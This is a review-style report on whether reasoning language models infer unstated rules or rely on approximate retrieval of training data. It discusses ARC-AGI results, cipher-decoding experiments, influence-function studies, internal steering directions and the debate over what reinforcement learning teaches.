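To tell whether errors come from unfamiliar rules or from the number of steps, an experiment must change one and hold the other constant. Comparing Apple's puzzles with each other does not do this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer online, but the three-pair version is centuries old, usually told about jealous husbands. The steps also differ, since a simple rule gives each move in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires a search.

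Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, provide a better comparison. They invented pairs of languages with made-up words, gave GPT-5 a grammar that covered both, and asked it to translate sentences. Each rule in the grammar shows how to build the same phrase in both languages. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second.

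The first language always used the English order of subject, verb, object. The second used the same order, or subject–object–verb, or object–verb–subject, which is the normal order in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. Word order made almost no difference to GPT-5's performance, which suggests that the rarity of the rules was not the problem.

Longer sentences lowered accuracy, noticeably beyond 20 words, and larger grammars lowered it even more. A larger grammar makes the right rule harder to find but adds few steps, because a ten-word sentence needs about the same number of rules whether the grammar contains a hundred or several thousand. Most of GPT-5's mistakes fit with difficulty finding the right rule. It often chose the wrong word from the second language, left a word untranslated or omitted one.

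Unfamiliar scripts also caused errors, even though the grammar and the number of steps stayed the same. GPT-5 did worse when the second language used Cyrillic letters instead of Latin ones, and worse still with Hebrew letters. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it got every sentence wrong, even the shortest. The scoring may explain part of this result, because it required an exact match and computers can store the same letter and marks in more than one way. But the decline from Latin to Cyrillic to plain Hebrew fits the retrieval hypothesis.

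The effect of an unfamiliar rule can also grow with the length of the task. If a rare rule makes a mistake slightly more likely at each step, the difference may barely show after five steps but be large after fifty. This may be why Llama 3.1 70B did so much worse with the less familiar logical operators in the first section, where the chains had eight or nine operations. A short test can therefore miss the effect of a rare rule, and a long one can exaggerate it. But Petty, Goe and Linzen found a negligible difference between common and rare word orders across the range of sentence lengths they tested.

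## Can reasoning models infer an unstated rule from a few examples?

A model given a rule in its prompt only has to work out what follows from it. If the prompt gives only examples, the model first has to propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it if it fails. Language models without reasoning training were very bad at this. The best reasoning models now match or beat people on tests of this ability, although a correct answer does not always mean that the model found the intended rule.

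### Three guesses about a row of squares

Suppose each example shows a row of red (R), green (G) and blue (B) squares, and the shorter row it turns into:

1. RRBBBG becomes BBB.
2. GGGGBBR becomes GGGG.
3. BBGGGBB becomes GGG.

The task is to work out what RRGBBBRR becomes.

"Keep the longest unbroken block" fits all three examples and gives BBB for the new row. "Keep the blue squares" fits the first example but would turn the second row into BB. "Keep the most common colour" fits the first two examples but would turn the third row, which has four blue squares and three green ones, into BBBB.

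Each guess at the rule, and each check of a guess, is an intermediate proposition. Once a model has written that its guess would turn BBGGGBB into BBBB, it can compare this with the example and drop the guess. The steps depend on which guesses fail, so the task is a search, unlike the zib-wog-zib problem in the first section.

Without the third example, "keep the most common colour" would fit everything in the prompt. A model that used this rule would still get many new rows right, such as RGGGGB, so it could score well with the wrong rule.

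### From 5% to 91% on grid puzzles

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet started. Each puzzle in the first two versions typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then draw the result for a new grid. In a study called H-ARC, people solved about 76% of the easier public puzzles in the first version and 64% of the harder ones.

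GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The first estimate of its cost at the lower computation setting was $17 to $20 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public training puzzles, which have the same format as the test puzzles, but the test puzzles themselves were private.

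ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with harder puzzles, each of which at least two people had solved within two attempts. OpenAI's public release of o3 scored less than 3%. The winner of that year's competition for open-source systems scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

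The competition scores are weak evidence about chains of thought, because a system built for these puzzles can do well without being a general reasoning model. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, but the puzzles were different.

### Games with no instructions

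ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the examples with small video games. At each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions. It is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do by trying them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, says its hidden set of games ["can't be memorized"](#).

A model can't have memorized solutions to the games in the hidden set, as ARC Prize argues. But it may know similar games from its training data, so a hidden game could be a new combination of familiar mechanics.

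The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean it finished 60% of the games.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
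| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December scores from Faisal.

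The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its replies. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort. The whole test cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $17,332 with the other. At a slightly lower effort setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 99.9%.

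Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the higher score, but this software mainly gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning. It does not change the model's weights or tell it how the games work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. These results suggest that the models build on what they worked out earlier, although condensing the conversation may account for part of the gain.

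Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

### Rules in a notation of the model's own

GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and which way part of a mechanism points. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

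This resembles the case that opened the first section. The note describes a situation in a hidden game in symbols the model defined itself, and later moves depend on the state the note records. The note alone does not prove that Astra used it. Proving that would take a test, such as changing "q2" to another direction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result vindicating but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects it to work best where a computer can check the answer.

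In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write its theory of each game as a program. Schema runs the program on the moves made so far, and the model revises its theory when a prediction fails. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it.

The comparison somewhat favors Schema. Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and anyone designing a harness can study the public games first. Neither advantage is likely to explain a gain of 82 points. Sol could evidently propose good rules but often failed to test them properly without help.

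### Chollet's explanation

Chollet explained o3's success by comparing a language model to a library of small programs. Training stores the programs in the weights, and a prompt retrieves the one that fits best. An ordinary model runs that program on the input, so it fails when a puzzle needs a program that is not in the library. A reasoning model can combine stored programs into a new one while it answers. On this view, the chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, and the model searches possible chains for one that works.

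In the puzzle with the coloured squares, the stored programs might be "split the row into blocks", "count the squares in each block" and "keep the largest". The model may never have seen the three together, but it can write them one after another. This is the recombination hypothesis from the first section, with a search added. Chollet inferred the search from o3's behaviour and heavy use of computation, because OpenAI had not published how the model worked.

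He also thought that o3 lacked a reliable way to check its ideas. Running a program written in code shows whether it gives the right grid, but a model has to judge a program written in English itself, and may get it wrong. Schema's results support this view, because running the rules as code helped so much. Astra's results suggest that the weakness was not permanent, since Astra did even better without a harness that tests rules as code.

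He was also concerned that o3 had learned to reason from examples people had produced, so it might do badly in areas those examples did not cover. A high score on ARC-AGI cannot rule this out, because developers can train models on large numbers of similar puzzles. The organisers are planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what they call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

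### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to solve puzzles and state the rule they had found for each. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a collection of simpler grids, each based on one idea, such as inside and outside. Quanta Magazine reports that the group found reasoning models could do very well by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

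Given the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules matched the intended ones much less often than people's did. Colours appear as digits in the text, which can create numerical patterns that nobody would notice in a coloured picture. Given images, the models were far less accurate, but in many cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to produce the right grid. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look better or worse at finding rules than it is.

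A model that takes a shortcut, by noticing an unintended pattern in the examples and applying it correctly, has still inferred a rule rather than retrieved one, even if the rule would fail on other grids. The rule a model states may also differ from the one it used.

People take shortcuts too. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from people and open reasoning models. For each wrong grid, the researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle and had a language model change a few lines. They kept the altered program only if it produced exactly that grid.

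This worked for about half of the wrong answers from both groups. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the least common object, but a person's answer matched a program that picked the rightmost one. Like "keep the most common colour", that rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third. Of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, about 21% matched a rule that fits only some of the examples. Another 2% matched a rule that fits every example, so those answers were arguably as valid as the official ones.

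The wrong rules also tended to be too simple. On the easier puzzles, programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% for a control that applied the same procedure to correct answers. The reasoning models also oversimplified, to a degree that depended on their reasoning effort. But the method can only find rules a few edits away from the correct one, so it may make people and models look more alike than they are.

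### When a chain of thought makes induction worse

A wrong guess early in a chain can make later steps wrong if the model builds on it instead of testing it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested for this with altered versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. Models read short records of play and had to state the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece moving in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

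Most models found more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, were right 55% to 65% of the time. The reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The gaps were similar in the other games.

In one poker game, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. GPT-4o suggested that the special pattern was probably based on primes. After reasoning for more than two and a half minutes, o3 concluded that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. This rule explains why the prime hand won, because five different primes are five different ranks. But it would also make five unrelated cards beat a pair, so one ordinary round could have ruled it out.

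Jin and colleagues describe this kind of failure with a formula for the error in the model's belief after step *k*:

*e<sub>k</sub>* = (1 − *γα*) *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub> − *γε<sub>k</sub>*

Here *γ* (between 0 and 1) is how far each step moves the belief, *α* (between −1 and 1) is how relevant the step is to the real rule, and *ε<sub>k</sub>* is random noise. With *γ* = 0.5, a fully relevant step (*α* = 1) halves the existing error. An irrelevant step (*α* = 0) leaves the error in place and adds noise, and a thoroughly misleading step (*α* = −1) increases the error by 50%.

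They also derive an optimal chain length, beyond which further reasoning makes the answer worse. This result holds only if the steps change as the chain goes on. If *γ*, *α* and the amount of noise stay the same, the expected squared error moves steadily in one direction. The formula also treats belief as shifting gradually, whereas a model that moves from "distinct ranks" to "prime numbers" has replaced one rule with another.

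The experiment is weaker evidence against reasoning models than it looks, because two of its comparisons were between a reasoning model and a much larger non-reasoning model. The DeepSeek reasoning model had 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B was compared with Qwen2.5-Max. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o does not have this obvious problem, but GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule was correct, which may have favoured its own way of describing rules.

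More recent results suggest the opposite. In the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. The highest setting also cost less overall, because Astra needed fewer moves. Astra could test its guesses by making moves, unlike the models that read a fixed record of play.

### Hidden rules for random words

Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested induction on strings that no model could have memorised. Each example starts with four random words. A hidden procedure picks two words, cuts them up and shifts their letters to make a new word. It does this three times, sometimes reusing words it has already made, and the third new word is the answer. The prompt contains 39 solved examples and a fortieth for the model to solve.

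Eight small open models all scored zero, even when the examples showed the intermediate words. Two of them were reasoning models, and the 1,000-token limit may have cut off their work, as a limit did for GPT-4o on the invented operator ZENT. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, a model with 7 billion weights got up to 67% right and one with 1.5 billion got 15%, but one with 0.5 billion still got almost none. The larger models may have learned how these puzzles cut and shift letters, so they would only have to infer which words the procedure combines.

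Kothapalli and colleagues' figures imply that the 7-billion-weight model answered correctly about 85% of the time when both intermediate words were right, but only about 37% of the time when at least one was wrong. It could succeed despite a wrong word because the answer did not always depend on both.

Including written steps in too many training examples caused a different problem. In a related task with abstract symbols, a small model trained only on examples with steps scored 93% when the prompt's examples also included steps, but 18% when those examples gave only answers. When about a third of the training examples included steps, the model scored 78% on the answer-only prompts. It had learned to work out the missing steps, which the first model's training never required.

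## What does a reasoning model take from its training data?

A language model that decodes a secret message could draw on several things it learned in training. It may have stored particular answers, such as the fact that "uryyb" is "hello" in a popular cipher. It may have learned a general procedure, such as moving each letter back along the alphabet. It may also have learned to combine procedures, for example by decoding an arithmetic problem and then solving it. The retrieval hypothesis is clearest when it refers to stored answers and wordings. It is harder to distinguish from the recombination hypothesis if models retrieve procedures.

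### Likely words and unlikely words

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. A shift of 13 (rot-13) is by far the most common online because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. It should also be the hardest to decode, since 13 places is the farthest a letter can be from its original, counting in either direction. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) used this mismatch to separate memorisation from calculation.

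Researchers gave GPT-4 seven-letter words encoded with a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They grouped the words by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to them. The most probable group included "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it decoded no words correctly for most shift sizes. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if each one-place step carried some risk of error, but it rose sharply at a shift of 13.

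On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the likely words and 26% of the nonsense. A breakdown for two of the shifts, with 100 words in each row, helps to explain the gap:

| Shift and kind of word | Every written letter correct | Final answer correct | Correct answer despite a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely words | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, likely words | 16 | 70 | 55 |
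| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 got every letter right about as often for nonsense as for likely words. The difference arose mostly at the end, when it put the letters together. After writing S, T, A and Z, for example, a model might answer "stay". This corrects a mistake if the word was "stay" but otherwise introduces one. So GPT-4 was using its knowledge of English somewhat like a spelling checker, rather than remembering the answer to the problem.

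The last row is harder to explain this way, because familiar words could not have helped GPT-4 with the 19 nonsense strings. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had a second way to decode rot-13, going directly from the coded text to the answer. It is very unlikely to have seen "xcbrouw" encoded in rot-13, so this method probably relied on units smaller than whole words, perhaps memorised translations of short groups of letters.

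Writing out the decoded letters still helped. When the prompt told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of answering immediately. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with sequences of numbers, so it could do the shift. Only part of its trouble with letters came from having to know their positions in the alphabet. When a prompt listed the positions and had GPT-4 do the shift as arithmetic, accuracy improved but still peaked at a shift of 13.

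### The same bias in o1, and later tests

Reinforcement learning reduced this reliance on likely answers but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on shift ciphers and found that its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. On highly probable messages, the model did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but on less probable ones it did worse with 12.

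Sometimes a rarer task barely reduced o1-preview's accuracy but required a longer chain of thought. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but disclosed its length. When the model formed acronyms from the first letter of each word, it got 100% right. With the second letter, a much rarer task, it got 99.9% right but used far more tokens. The recombination hypothesis predicts this pattern for unfamiliar material. The 47% accuracy on improbable messages fits the retrieval hypothesis better, since the rule for decoding a message does not depend on what the message says.

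McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may favour probable text as it writes each step, or it may consider several lines of reasoning and favour the one whose answer looks most plausible.

Newer models can do much better on short tasks with unfamiliar strings. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models. Their combined accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with high reasoning effort. All the improvement was on invented words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorised. Two Claude models got every answer right with and without reasoning.

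In a harder test, a model did favour the familiar. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 received text in an unnamed language, with each letter replaced by another according to a secret key. It consistently guessed that the language was English when it was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. But breaking such a code normally takes a lot of text and an analysis of letter frequencies, so this failure is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.1 could apply a key it had been given.

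### Phrases that training made familiar

In the cipher experiments, researchers inferred memorisation from patterns in the answers. Searching the training data is more direct, and researchers can do this with OLMo 2, an open model. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored individual tokens in the chains of thought of its 13-billion-weight version.

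For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable choices and counted how often each one followed the same preceding words in the training data. The score is the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and these counts. It is 1 if the two orderings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two other scores use words that often appear in the same documents as the token. One takes these words from the question, and the other takes them from earlier in the model's answer.

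In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is frequent in the training data, and the score for that token was 0.81. The model seems to have completed a common phrase instead of reporting the count.

Li and colleagues also made rarer versions of familiar problems. When they made the numbers in school word problems larger, changed them to decimals or wrote them in binary, accuracy fell from 82% to 26%. The scores were higher for correct steps than for wrong ones on the original problems, but lower on the rarer versions. This suggests that familiar phrases help when they fit the problem but mislead otherwise. However, arithmetic with large or binary numbers is also harder, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure memorisation alone.

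A task about capitalising book titles shows the difference between recalling an answer and deriving it. With ordinary titles, OLMo 2 got 88% right when it answered immediately, probably because it could recall how the titles looked, but only 27% when it wrote out steps. When it had to capitalise only the last word, it got 48% right when it answered immediately and slightly more, 53%, when it wrote out steps.

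The paper attributes up to 67% of wrong tokens to local memorisation, meaning a preference for common continuations of the last few words. The method assigns every wrong token to whichever of the three memorisation scores is highest, and it has no category for mistakes unrelated to memorisation. The 67% is therefore local memorisation's share among three candidates, on the task where that share was largest. High scores do help locate errors to some extent, since the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random. But a model's preferences will often match common phrasing even when it has calculated correctly, so a high score alone does not show that it retrieved anything from memory.

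### An internal direction for recall and reasoning

Another approach looks for the difference inside the model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that mainly require reasoning, such as school mathematics, and questions that mainly require recall, such as trivia. They recorded a model's internal activity *h* at the last token of each question, before it began to answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

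*r* = (average *h* over reasoning questions) − (average *h* over recall questions)

This gives a direction in the space of possible activity. In four families of small models, the two kinds of questions fell on opposite sides of a boundary along this direction. Programming problems, which need both abilities, lay near the boundary.

The researchers then added a multiple of *r* to the activity while the model answered, pushing it towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Pushing towards recall on GSM8K instead hurt accuracy more on a version with changed numbers and details than on the original. Hong and colleagues think the models had memorised some of the original problems, so they could still answer them with less reasoning.

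It is less clear that the direction represents reasoning itself. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found that a single direction in a very small Qwen model could sort 400 mathematics and trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy. A program that used only which words appeared in each question reached 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, so the direction may largely reflect subject matter.

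Researchers also disagree about whether the direction survives reinforcement learning. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that it rotated by only 5 or 6 degrees during training in two Qwen models. Nabi compared the directions in a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.453, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees. The results are not directly comparable, because Nabi averaged over all the layers and used a trained model released by someone else, while Xia and colleagues took the direction from the final layer and followed their own training runs. A newly calculated direction still separated the questions almost perfectly in Nabi's trained model, so the model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction.

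Xia and colleagues used the direction to guide training, adding reward for varied responses on the reasoning side and reducing it for responses on the recall side. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of AIME 2025 competition problems per attempt, compared with 10.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeating the training with a random direction would show whether this gain depends on what the direction represents.

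Steering gives less clear results outside mathematics. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), pushing models towards recall often helped with idioms slightly more than pushing them towards reasoning, and the paper concludes that the two are "not cleanly separable". A more basic limit is that Hong and colleagues, like Nabi, measured the direction at the end of the question, so it describes the kind of problem the model has received rather than how it writes its chain of thought. A model could recognise a reasoning problem and then write every step from stored patterns.

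### Documents that show how to do it

If a model learns procedures, its ability to solve a problem should depend on documents that demonstrate the method, even if they contain different numbers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) tested this by estimating how much individual training documents contributed to a model's answers.

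The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes, but that would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. It asks how the probability of the answer would change if a document counted slightly more in training:

influence of *x* = −∇*f*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*x*)

Here *L*(*x*) is the model's loss on document *x*, and its gradient ∇*L*(*x*) shows how training on that document pushes the weights. *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse converts the push into an estimated change in the weights, which is smaller where the rest of the training data constrains them more tightly. *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, including any written steps, and ∇*f* shows how much that change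 would affect *f*. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

*H* is too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers approximated it. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a small fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number at random.

They then scored 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones. Each mathematical question required doing two-step arithmetic, solving a linear equation, or finding the slope of the line between two points, (*y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>)/(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

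| | 7-billion-weight model | 35-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | Two questions | None |
| Slope questions with a document showing the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documents that showed how to find a slope included a piece of JavaScript and a multiple-choice question about the formula. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. This did not happen for most factual questions, or for most control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Code was also influential. Documents from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange appeared among the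 most influential about ten times as often as chance would predict.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained the result of a step but ranked outside the top 500. A lack of answers in the 5 million documents therefore does not fully explain why they were missing from the top 500. The researchers conclude that the models were applying learned procedures in a way unlike retrieval.

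One weakness of the method is that it measures each document's influence separately. If thousands of pages contain 7 − 4 = 3, giving one of them slightly more weight changes almost nothing, so a model could have memorised the answer without any single page having much influence. This may explain part of the arithmetic result, but it is less convincing for the slopes, where the exact numbers are less likely to recur and the link to documents showing how to calculate a slope was clearest.

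The 5 million documents were also only a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. A bigger limitation for this report is that they studied models fine-tuned to follow instructions, before any reinforcement learning for reasoning, so their results suggest where the procedures come from but not how later training affects them.

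### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Reinforcement learning can only reward successful chains of thought that a model already produces. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more often.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that it only amplifies. They found that base models, which have not had this training, can match trained models if they get many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

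1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On this view, training has made a rare success common, but the base model could already produce the successful chain.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A comparison at large *k* therefore has to check the written steps or use tasks, such as programming, where guesses rarely work.

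Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does teach something new. They first taught a model individual string functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. Afterwards, the model could handle deeper combinations than those it had been trained on.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied when this works. They invented biographies and asked questions that combined facts in the prompt with facts in the model's weights. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall that person's business partner. Each question needed two to five such links.

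Before any reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model received one of two kinds of supervised training, in which it learned to imitate worked answers. It practised either recalling facts and reading facts from the prompt as separate skills, or answering questions that required both.

| Supervised training | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | A relation absent from all training questions |
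|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained on combined questions got 76% of new sequences right, so Cheng and colleagues' claim that it relied on rote memorisation is too strong. The model struggled when a question involved a relation, such as "adviser", that no training question had used.

Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned the skills separately, but hardly changed the model trained on combined questions. The first model also did better on unfamiliar relations, no matter how the researchers divided the combined questions between the two stages of training. When they left out either skill, reinforcement learning no longer generalised well. In some versions of the comparison, the model trained on combined questions had seen far fewer supervised examples, which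 makes those versions less fair. But it still did worse on unfamiliar relations even when it had seen more.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new combined skills if a model already has the parts. The rise in accuracy alone does not prove this, since the model trained on separate skills already answered 24% to 35% of combined questions correctly, and reinforcement learning could have amplified those successes. They report that a pass@*k* analysis also supports their conclusion.

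The two sides may partly be describing the same change at different scales. If a base model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.3, it will complete the whole chain about once in 170,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost never succeed. If training on shorter chains raises the probability to 0.9 per step, the model will complete 35% of the ten-step chains. Training has only amplified a step that the model could already do, but in practice the ability to finish the chain is new. The findings of Yue and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues could therefore both be right, with amplification more visible on problems that a base model can sometimes solve.

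The training method matters too. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 32.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Xia and colleagues raised this to 45.8% by using the reasoning direction in training. A limit found with one training method may therefore not apply to others.

### The strongest case for approximate retrieval

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares a model's written steps to a person mumbling to jog their memory. The words may matter little as long as they bring up something useful, although related words may help more. He argues that reasoning models improve fastest at mathematics and coding because a computer can check the results. Training can then reward steps that lead to correct answers, and the model can learn to imitate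 and combine such steps without learning a general algorithm.

This hypothesis is most plausible if the stored patterns are small. A model would then need only many examples of each kind of step and a way to match the current step to similar ones, even if it had never seen a similar problem solved from start to finish. That would explain how it can write sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. It would also explain why o1-preview decoded probable messages more accurately, why it sometimes did better with a shift of 13 than with 12, and why GPT-5 made more translation errors when only the alphabet changed.

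The comparison with mumbling is weaker. In some of the experiments with altered chains, changing one number in the steps changed later results to exactly what follows from the new number. That should not happen if the steps only helped the model recall what it had learned.

The approximate retrieval hypothesis becomes harder to refute as the stored patterns it assumes get smaller. A model with a pattern for moving any letter back three places has, in effect, learned the rule. The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts that accuracy falls as material becomes less like the training data, even when the number and difficulty of the steps stay the same.

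A cipher could provide such a test. An experimenter could give a model a random table that replaces each letter with another, and ask it to decode both ordinary words and random strings. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, ways to order the alphabet, so the model would almost certainly never have seen the table. The words and strings would need to split into the same number of tokens, as in Prabhakar and colleagues' experiment, to keep spelling difficulties similar. If the model relies on approximate retrieval, it should do better on the ordinary words and tend to turn random strings into real words. Approximate retrieval would be the wrong explanation for this task if the model decoded both equally well, even in long messages, and changed the right letters when the experimenter changed one entry in the table.

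A model that passed this test might still have learned from its training data how to use a substitution table. Whether that would support Kambhampati's hypothesis depends on what counts as retrieval. If retrieval means reproducing stored answers or text that resembles reasoning, the result would be evidence against his hypothesis, because each decoded letter would have come from the table in the prompt. If retrieval includes using any learned method, the result would fit his hypothesis, but a person doing long division would also be retrieving, and the recombination hypothesis would no longer conflict with his. Ruis and colleagues use the narrower meaning when they distinguish procedural knowledge from retrieval. That meaning is more useful because it makes his hypothesis falsifiable.

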